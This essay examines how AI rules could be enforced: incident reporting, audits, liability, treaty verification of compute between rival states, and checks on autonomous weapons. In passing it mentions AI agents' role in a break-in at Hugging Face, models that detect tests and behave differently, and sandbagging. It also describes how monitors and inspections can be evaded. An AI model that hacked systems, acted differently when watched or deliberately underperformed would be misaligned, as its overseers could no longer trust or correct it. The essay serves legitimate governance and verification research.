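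Reporting deadlines typically start only when the company notices an incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the maker learns of its model's involvement. OpenAI took nine days to discover its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in but acknowledged it a day later, so it could have met such a deadline. This rule also gives a company that monitors its agents carelessly more time than one that monitors them well. An authority could counter this by requiring a minimum of monitoring and by basing penalties on the date of the breach.

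Another remedy is outside auditing. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and external auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a signatory that ignores it risks damage to its reputation but not the loss of a permit. Illinois has an AI audit law, and California has a register of AI auditors.

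How well audits work depends greatly on who chooses and pays the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and their factories cut their emissions. A register may keep out unqualified auditors, but it would not produce this effect if companies still picked and paid their own.

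Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories. Anthropic has committed to this, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. The American nuclear regulator already keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. These inspectors can see a problem before the company has decided whether to report it, and can ask the staff about it. An evaluator at an AI laboratory could also examine unreleased models, which matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test.

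A few evaluators could not read everything that thousands of agents do, but they could use random samples and planted violations. This would depend more on access and time than on a more capable AI. The evaluators' independence would be harder to secure. A company that admits them voluntarily can ask them to leave, and evaluators who work alongside the staff for years may come to share their views. The nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector stays at one plant for this reason.

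### Where nobody can be made to pay

The company responsible for a robotaxi is easy to identify, because the same one usually develops the software and runs the cars. Smith expects this to change. One company may write the driving software, another may put it in a vehicle and a third may buy the vehicle. AI agents often have such a chain already, from the developer of the model to the firm that builds a product on it and the customer who gives the orders. Since January 2026, California law has barred all of them from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though a court must still divide the blame among them.

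A firm with few assets has little to fear from a lawsuit. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a firm worth €2 million runs an agent that has a 1% chance of causing €100 million of damage. The expected damage is €1 million, so society gains from a safeguard that removes the risk for €100,000. But the firm can lose no more than €2 million, so its own expected loss is only €20,000 and it saves money by leaving out the safeguard.

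If insurance were compulsory, an insurer that had to cover the full damage would charge about €1 million without the safeguard and much less with it, so the firm would buy the safeguard or close. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. An insurer of an AI agent would have to estimate the 1% without a long record of accidents. Insurance also cannot cover a disaster that costs more than the insurers own. For harm on that scale, an authority has to rely on licensing, because compensation would come too late and be too small.

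Licensing in turn requires somebody who needs the licence. When a company runs its model on its own computers, it can change or withdraw the model for every user at once, as Waymo does with its software. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and retrain it to remove the safeguards. An authority can still punish the publisher, and the threat of punishment may make others more careful about what they release, but a recall would not affect the copies other people run.

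Rules are even harder to enforce against anonymous operators. Somebody who runs such a copy from another country under a false name has no permit to revoke, and a court would not know whom to summon. Victims may see the damage but be unable to trace it to a person. A more capable monitor at the regulator's office would not help unless it had access to the operator's system. But the operator needs computers and may rent them from a company that can be identified and can close the operator's account.

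## Verifying computing power between rival states

Neither the United States nor China can license or fine the other's AI laboratories, but each could try to track the other's AI chips. A government that wants to break a treaty in secret still needs computers, as does an operator using a false name. Chips are easier to track than algorithms because training a frontier model takes thousands of them for months, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, while a spy can copy an algorithm onto a memory stick.

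Counting objects worked for nuclear weapons. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, where they X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, and they did not need to know how to build one. If a similar check works for chips, premise 5 of the argument for AI monitors, that the checker must be at least as capable as the system checked, is false for rules about computing power. A power meter can measure the electricity a model uses without being as capable as the model, and the model can't change the reading through persuasion.

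Chips are harder to inspect than crates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

### Four claims to check

The fullest plan so far is that of Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND Corporation. Each state would declare its large collections of AI chips and what it used them for, through technology that keeps the details secret. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips, and the plan covers work that occupies that many for several months. The inspecting state then has to check four claims:

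| Claim | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|
| The chips really did the declared work | Declare a harmless model and train another one |
| The declared models, data and code have the required properties | Declare a model honestly and hope nobody notices that it skipped a required test |
| Known data centres did no other large-scale work | Declare only part of the month's work |
| There are no large hidden collections of chips | Put a data centre inside an ordinary-looking factory |

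A state that plans to cheat will cheat on the claim that is hardest to check. If inspectors would catch 95% of cheats on each of the first three claims but only 20% on the fourth, they would catch about 20% overall. Better power meters would not help until the search for hidden chips improved.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, notes that American, European and Chinese rules rely partly on developers' own reports, which do not replace outside checks.

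Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, or *layers*: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. Each could in principle check all four claims. If the layers have different blind spots, a cheat who gets past one may still be caught by another.

### Chips that report on themselves

The first layer of verification uses the AI chips. A chip with *secure boot* starts only if its basic software carries an approved signature. That software could record what the chip runs and sign the record with a secret key stored inside the chip. The signed record would show that a model was produced from particular code and data, or that it gave a particular answer.

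A related feature, *confidential computing*, lets two parties put encrypted data into a program that both have already read. One state could then test another's model without seeing the model or revealing the test questions. An article in Lawfare presents such techniques as a way for the United States and China to check each other without giving up secrets. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* and wants tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did.

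Designers could go further and make chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a digital licence. This would also deal with hidden data centres, since chips without a licence would soon be useless. But whoever issued the licences could switch off a rival's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

The main weakness of this layer is that the state under inspection owns the chips and can attack them for as long as it likes. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had passed a demanding certification. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security features. Rivals must also worry about who designed and made the chip. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120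 billion.

Proving a chip's location requires less from the chip than proving what it is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that answer signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the server. The method needs no on-site inspector and can keep the chip's exact location secret. It fails if somebody extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from elsewhere.

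### Taps on the cables

Inspectors can monitor chips from outside instead of trusting them. A *network tap* copies some of the data that chips send one another. When many chips train a model together, they must keep exchanging updates to billions of numbers. If a data centre is only answering users' questions, as its operator claims, it should produce much less of this traffic.

Engineers can add taps between existing servers, but the fastest connections run between chips inside a server. Manufacturers keep the designs of these connections secret and sometimes build the communication hardware into the same package as the chip. Baker and colleagues think the strongest taps would require redesigning this hardware. Taps are also useless on encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key.

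The taps could contain spying equipment. To guard against this, both states could agree on one simple, open design and take apart a random sample of the devices. Cankaya's draft for a sealed inspection room also relies on taps, but avoids part of the problem by splitting the light in a fibre-optic cable. The splitter has no electronics and cannot alter the signal, so each state can read its own copy on computers it trusts. The inspecting state's computer in the building may send out only hashes (short codes that reveal later changes to a record) and some signed messages. The owner calculates the same hashes to check that nothing else leaves.

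Cankaya designed this mainly for models that answer requests, because a second computer can repeat one answer with little computation. Training is harder to repeat because every chip normally waits for results from all the others. An audit might therefore require the whole data centre to redo its work since the last saved copy of the model.

Another option is to restrict how fast a group of chips can exchange data with the outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips that have fast links to one another but only a very slow link to the outside. A link of one megabyte a second can carry about 250,000 tokens (pieces of words) of text each second. But it would take 39 hours to send one full set of updates for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Chips can train across a slow link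 if they exchange compressed updates only occasionally, so the limit makes joint training much slower but may not stop it.

### Accounting for ten thousand chips

A further layer combines simple instruments, such as power meters, with arithmetic. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they do useful work at 40% of their top speed. This percentage is their *utilisation*. Thirty days have 2,592,000 seconds, so in a month the data centre performs

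$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 1.04 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. This is just over the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

If the owner declares a training run of only $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about $4.4 \times 10^{24}$ remain unexplained, or 42% of the month's work. That is enough to hide the training of a capable model, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for the main training of its V3 model in 2024.

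The owner may have an innocent explanation, since at 23% utilisation the same chips would have done only the declared amount of computation. Power meters can show whether the chips were idle, but a badly written program may use nearly as much electricity as a well-written one. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume the chips were used efficiently and calculate how many chip-hours the declared run should have taken. At 40% utilisation, it would have needed about 4.2 million chip-hours, while the data centre had 7.2 million available.

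This assumption can be too low or too high. If inspectors assume 40% but the engineers secretly reach 50%, the chips perform $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The owner can declare $1.04 \times 10^{25}$, which seems to account for every chip-hour, and use the remaining $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ in secret, which adds up to another $10^{25}$ after four months. If inspectors assume 50% and an honest owner reaches only 40%, a fifth of the chip-hours look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors' side help such an owner improve its programs, perhaps with payment.

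More detailed measurements may narrow the error. Different kinds of work use power in different patterns, so inspectors could compare the measured pattern with that of the declared work on similar chips. But two kinds of work may have similar patterns. Baker and colleagues imagine one server that can do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second that can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. The owner declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but swaps the jobs and does 200 of each, so half the work stays secret. Inspectors can prevent this by requiring the declared jobs to run on the servers that suit them best.

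The most precise form of sensor-based verification needs a sensor for every AI chip, and Nvidia alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less exact. Neither approach requires a more capable AI to check compliance, but nobody has yet shown that either works against a state that tries to defeat it.

### Repeating a sample of the work

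An owner's accounts can add up even if the declared work never happened. The owner could report a month of weather simulations but have used the chips for something else. The inspecting state therefore needs to repeat some of the declared work on computers that both sides guard.

During training, developers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*. Suppose there are 1,000 intervals between checkpoints. Inspectors choose 30 at random, retrain the model from the start of each interval, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. This takes 3% of the original run's computing power. If the developer faked a tenth of the intervals, the inspectors have a 96% chance of choosing at least one of them.

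A better forger would join the records of two real training runs, so that only the interval at the join is false. Thirty random checks have a 3% chance of including that interval. Baker and colleagues recommend also running tests that need little computing power on every interval, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's weights. Another test is whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised its most recent training data. Researchers have tried such tests in only a few experiments.

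The owner can also cheat in the program it hands over. A supposed training program might copy finished results from a data file instead of calculating them. A program that answers users might switch to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. Inspectors can look for such tricks by rerunning some of the program's intermediate steps and requiring it to follow a fixed structure.

Even an honest owner's results may be hard to reproduce, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. For models that answer requests, Baker and colleagues describe how the owner can address this by recording its random choices, keeping requests in their original groups and using whole-number arithmetic.

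Repeating recorded work also helps with models that recognise tests and behave differently during them. The model receives exactly the same input as before, so if the calculation is reproducible, it must give the same output. Unlike a staged test, the repeat would therefore expose a mismatch if a model that behaved badly in use behaved well when checked.

### Insiders who might talk

The remaining layers depend on people. Large AI projects involve many employees, any of whom might report a breach. If each of $n$ people who know of the breach reports it with probability $p$, and they decide independently, the formula for random samples also gives the chance of at least one report:

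$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4, including 85 core contributors, and 1,254 listed by Google DeepMind for its Gemini models. The table compares these groups with a secret team of 20.

| People who know | 1% chance that each reports | 0.1% chance | 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 85 | 57% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 287 | 94% | 25% | 2.8% |
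| 1,254 | almost 100% | 71% | 12% |

Loyalty and fear reduce $p$. With 287 insiders, a fall in $p$ from 1% to 0.1% cuts the chance of detection from 94% to about 25%. Fear also makes the insiders' decisions less independent. If there is an even chance that arrests and surveillance have silenced everybody, the 94% falls to 47%, and adding more insiders could never raise it above 50%. A state can also divide the work so that few people know its purpose.

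A *whistleblower programme* is meant to raise $p$. In the United States, the SEC reported awarding about $600 million in 2023 to people who exposed financial offences. Under an AI treaty, all relevant employees would attend meetings of equal length at an office guarded by the inspecting state, so that nobody could tell who had talked. They could check the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. For example, an engineer who had worked on a large training run would notice if the declaration omitted it. To protect trade secrets, the parties would agree beforehand which questions the inspectors could ask.

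Rewards may also attract false reports. If each of 1,254 innocent employees had a 0.1% chance of making one, an honest state would have a 71% chance of facing at least one accusation. Baker and colleagues propose paying only for reports that other evidence confirms.

Interviews can also catch people who do not intend to reveal anything. If two engineers say they worked on the same weather model, they should separately give similar accounts of its size and faults. But conspirators can rehearse their answers. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

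Intelligence agencies can recruit agents, intercept messages and break into computers without a rival state's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. Weaker states could rely on a stronger state's intelligence, but outsiders may find that intelligence hard to verify. Spying can also increase distrust.

These layers need little new technology, so states could start them soonest. Their effectiveness is uncertain and may fall as AI takes over engineers' work. If automation reduced the number of people who knew about a secret run from 287 to 20, the chance of a report would drop from 94% to 18%, with each person's chance of reporting, $p$, still at 1%. Baker and colleagues suggest training the AI systems that do engineers' work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but that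 person would then be another potential whistleblower.

### Chips that nobody declared

Tracking advanced chips may be the most reliable way to search for hidden data centres, because few factories can make them. Inspectors would register each chip when it leaves the factory and later ask to see a random sample. If a state secretly moved 10,000 of its million registered chips, an inspector who asked to see 299 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was missing. The state would have to produce the sample quickly, so that it had no time to bring back the chips it had moved.

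This check finds only chips that went missing after registration. States would also need to trace the millions already sold, stop smuggling and watch for secret factories. Satellites can help, but servers with 10,000 high-end chips use roughly 12 megawatts, no more than an ordinary factory might. A state can also build underground or under water. Such projects need specialist builders and suppliers, who may reveal them.

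How much a state can verify about a rival's computing power depends on access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides ten methods into three groups: those that need little or no consent, those that need the other state's permission, and those that rely on rules for advanced hardware. A state that loses the right to inspect must rely on satellites and spies, which may find a building but reveal little about the work inside.

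### From proposals to racks of chips

The proposals differ mainly in how much new technology they rely on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* stresses that access can often replace technology. Inspectors allowed to enter could count chips and install cameras immediately. Most of its other methods need years of research, but it estimates that engineers could take under two years to design and test one version of a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work.

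In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions: states can train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, need fewer and fewer operations to train models with the same abilities, and use AI for military secrets that a treaty must both govern and protect. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious work. This would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides could trust. The difficult assumptions make the estimate more persuasive, but it depends on hardware that has not yet been shown to withstand determined attackers.

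*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The layers in Baker and colleagues' plan fit fairly naturally into these categories, with interviews under oversight, signed records of computations under proof, and taps and meters under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. They also want the two countries to develop methods that both can trust, and that trust may matter as much as technical quality.

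Engineers have begun to build parts of a verification system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is combining network taps with repeated calculations, and is also working on power analysis and ways to wipe a computer's memory. Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers. A government-funded team attacks the system, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a better test than a demonstration by the builders, but neither project has yet shown that its method can withstand a state's attempts to defeat it, and one rack is far smaller than a data centre with 10,000 chips.

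Interest in such work grew in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for international agreements on the pace of automated AI research. The research organisation IFP recommends that the US use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) advises states to begin with an incomplete system, provided they have the authority to close its gaps quickly once the political will exists.

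### Fewer operations for the same abilities

A fixed limit on operations weakens as algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, abilities that took $10^{25}$ operations in December 2024 would take about $1.25 \times 10^{24}$ in December 2026, which the 10,000 chips in the example could perform in less than four days. This is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues' range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time gives between about $4 \times 10^{23}$ and $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

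Released models weaken the limit further, because somebody else has already done the main training. DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model and then trained it further to reason through problems. The company reported in 2025 that this further training, which produced its R1 model, cost $294,000 and took about 147,000 chip-hours. That is 2% of the chip-hours available in a month at the example data centre, far less than the 20% error that a wrong guess about utilisation can cause. With 512 chips, the work would take twelve days. A plan designed to detect thousands of chips working for months would probably miss a secret project of this size.

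Cheats can also split a large project among small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a ban on large training runs would encourage this, and says inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. If they monitored only larger sites, two sites of 5,000 chips could together do the same work as the example data centre. A limit on outside connections would help, because a group of 128 chips working alone would need a little over six years to perform $10^{25}$ operations at 40% utilisation.

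Lower thresholds would catch more projects but require inspectors to visit universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. Eventually they might have to monitor consumer computers, which few people would accept. Baker and colleagues want verification to cover the most advanced models, so that governments learn about new dangers early and can prepare defences before dangerous abilities become cheap. They do not expect it to prevent the spread of a given ability forever. If defences take longer to prepare, states could also restrict chip production, at considerable cost.

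Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous AI research. Restricting research would address one cause of the erosion, better algorithms. But a small team can test many ideas on few chips, so verifying the research limits would depend more on insiders and spies than on measuring chip use.

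### When a verified model breaks the law

Checks on computing power can establish which model ran in a data centre and which tests it took, but not whether it acted lawfully. Suppose an inspecting state confirms that the owner ran the declared model, that the model passed all the agreed tests, that the computing accounts add up and that no chip is missing. All of this would still be true if a user then asked the model to break into a hospital's computers and it did.

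This limitation does not matter for a rule such as "train no model with more than $10^{25}$ operations", because the rule itself concerns computing. A ban on training with certain biological data is harder to verify, because an owner may disguise the data. Checking a rule against unlawful acts requires somebody to read what the model did and apply the law. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules and tests as a separate, unsolved problem, and note that even perfect tests would not help with a model that inspectors did not suspect existed.

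Computing checks still make the judge's work easier. The owner cannot substitute a better-behaved model, and the inspectors can draw their sample from a complete record. They can also test an exact copy of the model as often as they like. But its answers remain hard to judge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the science of evaluation as still in its early stages, and Harack and colleagues list *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, as an open problem.

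Some of the schemes use AI for this part. An AI inspector that both states trust could evaluate another model in secret, and the states would erase the inspector's memory afterwards. AI could also search an owner's training data and code for hidden tricks, design new tests as it finds suspicious details, and help prove that the verification software has no flaws. Baker and colleagues base their detailed designs on fixed software tests, in case neither human nor AI auditors are available.

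An auditor that reads code has to find tricks devised by a rival's best engineers and models, so a less capable auditor would be at a disadvantage. A treaty can reduce that disadvantage by requiring owners of computing power to write their training programs in a plain, prescribed form, with separate parts for calculating errors and for updating the model. Inspectors can then check most parts with simple software and concentrate on the rest. However, nobody can impose such a form on all the requests that users make to a model in ordinary language.

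## Checking limits on autonomous weapons

Inspectors cannot count drones as they would count racks of AI chips in a data centre, which stays in one place and uses megawatts of electricity. An armed drone can fit in a rucksack, and Ukraine alone made more than a million drones in 2024. Armies also keep moving their weapons and hide them from the states that would want to inspect them.

*Autonomous weapons* find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), describes them as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if a person chose the type of target beforehand.

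The difference between a supervised weapon and an autonomous one may be a few lines of code. Suppose a drone's software finds and follows vehicles, then waits for an operator to approve an attack. An engineer can remove that last step without changing the drone's appearance, weight or chips. The change needs no large training run, so a rival that tracked every data centre would not notice it either. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) compares the conversion to throwing a switch. Even if inspectors could read a drone's software, the owner could change it after they left, which Harack and colleagues call the *software update problem*.

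A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, as Gubrud and Altmann point out, because most of these vehicles have no room for a crew. But it would forbid the remotely controlled drones that many armies now depend on. Gubrud and Altmann also expect a powerful new autonomous weapon to need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. That is probably true of a swarm that attacks warships, but less so of an existing drone with one instruction removed.

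### Meaningful human control

Campaigners most often propose a rule requiring *meaningful human control*. Roughly, a person must have enough information, time and power over the weapon to make a real decision about the use of force, and must be accountable for that decision. States have not agreed on what such control requires.

The UN draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the targets, duration, area and number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself, and make sure that people can deactivate it in time. A weapon could therefore make several attacks within those limits without further human approval. Turkey told the experts that the wording sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control, according to a UN transcript.

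Gubrud and Altmann would require a human decision for every use of force. The commander would have to be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, or even on data a machine has processed. A commander who could not do so would have to hold fire. Read literally, this would rule out most modern weapons, because almost every digital camera processes its data before anyone sees a picture.

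Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argues that requiring human control also makes compliance easier to check. To confirm that a weapon has no autonomous mode, inspectors would have to search all its software, which armies would not allow. They would need evidence about only one event to confirm that a person controlled a particular attack. Pérez-Acle similarly advises regulators to require a visible act that a finite record can confirm.

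An inspector would have to know who was operating the weapon, what was on the screen, how long the operator had to look at it, what command the operator gave, and whether that command caused the weapon to fire. If the record shows 40 approvals in 40 seconds, the inspector can easily tell that nobody examined the targets properly. But if the operator took a minute over each one, the inspector cannot tell whether the operator weighed the evidence or just trusted the computer's suggestion.

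### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other academics. Their scheme gives inspectors evidence of human control without giving them a weapon's secrets:

1. The operator's console saves the data from just before each attack. This includes the images on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. Both people may carry their codes on physical keys, without which the weapon does not work.
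2. A "glass box", a recorder whose design and software are public, calculates a hash of this record. It stores the hash with the time of the command.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon. That box separately notes when the weapon fired and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit from time to time, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes. The state keeps the full records.
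5. If somebody disputes an attack, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks it against the hash.

Suppose a drone fires at a truck and witnesses claim that nobody was controlling it. If the console logged the command at 14:03:07, the command could have caused a shot at 14:03:09 but not one at 14:03:05. If the state has edited even one frame of the video since it was hashed, the hash will no longer match.

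The scheme can therefore prove that the state has not altered the record, that a command came before the shot, and that the weapon was in contact with the console. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove a particular person gave the command. Software might have given it while somebody had their hands on the controls. The hash prevents forgery after the attack but not during it, and a state with good video-generating software might now produce false footage while the attack is under way.

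The scheme would also work poorly for many of today's weapons. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own glass box, leaving only the console's record. Jamming can cut the radio link that the second box depends on. Gubrud and Altmann's rule already bars a weapon that has lost contact with its operator from choosing a target, but jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons. A state could also keep a separate, unregistered fleet.

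Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who stole the organisation's database would find only "strings of gibberish". This seems too optimistic, because the time stamps would show when and how often a state's weapons had fired. As a remedy, Harack and colleagues suggest combining the hashes from many weapons into one and sending it once a day or once a week.

Gubrud would add some random inspections to those that follow a disputed attack. Inspectors could check a sample of 299 records with little work, and that would usually be enough to expose a 1% breach rate. But the state would have to show them records of 299 of its own attacks, which could reveal its tactics and equipment.

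### Guardians inside weapons

*Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an article by the Etzionis in the journal *Issues in Science and Technology*, supports a pause in developing autonomous weapons and an attempt to ban the fully autonomous ones. The Etzionis doubted that anyone could draw a clear line, since all software has some autonomy, so they also proposed an AI guardian to keep each weapon within fixed limits. The guardian would stop the weapon from attacking mosques, schools and dams, or from relying on a single source of intelligence. It would also call off an attack if a child ran into the target area, which the Etzionis say only an AI could do fast enough. People would keep the power to shut everything down, for example when the enemy surrenders.

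A guardian with these duties could be less capable than the weapon. To protect a dam, it needs the dam's coordinates and the weapon's position, much like a collision-avoidance system with a stored map. Recognising a child in a blurred image is much harder, but doesn't require the ability to plan an attack.

A scholar at the Hastings Center and Yale's bioethics centre criticised the Etzionis' article in *Eyes on AI*, a reply published in Issues in Science and Technology. The scholar points out that the Etzionis never mention international humanitarian law. The scholar also objects to their examples, Israel's Iron Dome and a South Korean sentry robot, because these are defensive systems and proposals for a ban focus on other weapons. The scholar thinks the main question is what human control to require before machines may kill people, and that the Etzionis say little about it.

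This criticism is fair, because a list of forbidden buildings covers only a small part of the law. A guardian that enforced the rest would have to judge proportionality, for which nobody has a formula. The guardian also belongs to the army that uses the weapon, so other states cannot tell whether it is installed or whether somebody switched it off before the attack. The Etzionis expect unreliable guardians to lose customers, as bad auditors do, but that will happen only if customers want oversight, and an army that is losing a war may prefer a guardian that approves everything.

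### What an army would have to reveal

A guardian would reassure a rival only if its owner could prove that it was there and working. Harack and colleagues examine four things that a state might try to prove about its weapons:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot fire the weapon | Inspectors examine the connection between computer and trigger | They see other parts of the design, and a distant computer could send the signal to fire |
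| The weapon is too limited for full autonomy | The state shows its processor, memory or power supply | These details also help an enemy |
| The weapon contains an approved AI model | The weapon reports a fingerprint of its model | The hardware does not exist yet, and some versions would prevent updates |
| The army used the weapon lawfully | The chip enforces simple rules, or inspectors check its logs | Armies may not accept a weapon that shuts down, and logs reveal operations |

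All four face the problem that an enemy can use almost any detail of a weapon to defeat it. An inspector who learns which radio frequency a drone uses also learns how to jam it. A data centre that trains a commercial model has secrets too, but revealing them is less likely to get soldiers killed.

Rules built into chips work in some civilian products. For example, consumer satellite-navigation receivers must stop working above certain speeds or heights, so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. Hikers never notice this limit, but a limit built into a weapon might get its gunner killed.

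For these reasons, Harack and colleagues conclude that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons face "severe political challenges". They rate such rules as verifiable to a "very limited" extent today and a "limited" extent after five years of serious work, much worse than the outlook for data centres. These ratings are rough estimates. They also concentrate on technical methods rather than on staff or institutions, so they may underestimate what insiders could reveal.

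States might eventually get round the problem by adapting a method designed for nuclear warheads. Physicists have demonstrated a way to confirm whether two objects match without revealing their design. Harack and colleagues think a similar method for autonomous weapons is possible in theory but still speculative. It would also have to deal with software, which the owner can change the day after an inspection.

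### Inspectors with something to measure

Nuclear and chemical inspectors can check physical materials, but a state that deletes an autonomous targeting program in front of inspectors may still have another copy. A simple nuclear bomb needs roughly eight kilograms of plutonium, which comes from reactors and large chemical plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that none has gone missing. A swab from a wall can also reveal particles of uranium that a state never declared. Chemical inspectors can watch a state burn or neutralise its stocks, and in 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile.

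Chlorine is a closer comparison. The chemical weapons treaty forbids its use as a weapon, but industry uses so much of it that nobody could account for every tonne. Inspectors therefore have to investigate attacks after they happen. OPCW investigators studied samples, gas cylinders and witness statements from the 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, and in 2023 they blamed the Syrian air force.

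Investigators of a drone attack could also collect wreckage and question witnesses, which might establish the type of drone and perhaps who launched it. But an attack looks much the same from the ground whether a person or a program chose the target. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in individual attacks.

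Some weapons bans have no inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets, which states regularly respect. Campaigners also publish a report that unofficially verifies the bans on landmines and cluster bombs. But mines and expanding bullets are physical objects that an expert can identify, and autonomy may be far more useful to an army than a blinding laser.

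### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines and incendiary weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. According to the chair's statement in a UN transcript, the expert group adopted a set of "elements" for a possible agreement on 4 September 2026 but did not settle whether the agreement would be legally binding.

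The treaty's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but major arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed this, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

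A binding protocol would not necessarily bring inspections. The draft of December 2025, which predates the version that the experts adopted in September, leaves the checking to each state. It says that states should review whether a new weapon is lawful, and review it again after any change that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. In principle this covers software updates, but the state that makes the update also reviews it. The draft also says that states should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission through machine learning without human intervention. This would address one of the Etzionis' worries if anyone could confirm that states were complying.

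States must have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law. The draft encourages states to exchange their methods of legal review voluntarily, subject to national security. It does not provide for international inspectors or a register of weapons, and it does not require sealed records of attacks.

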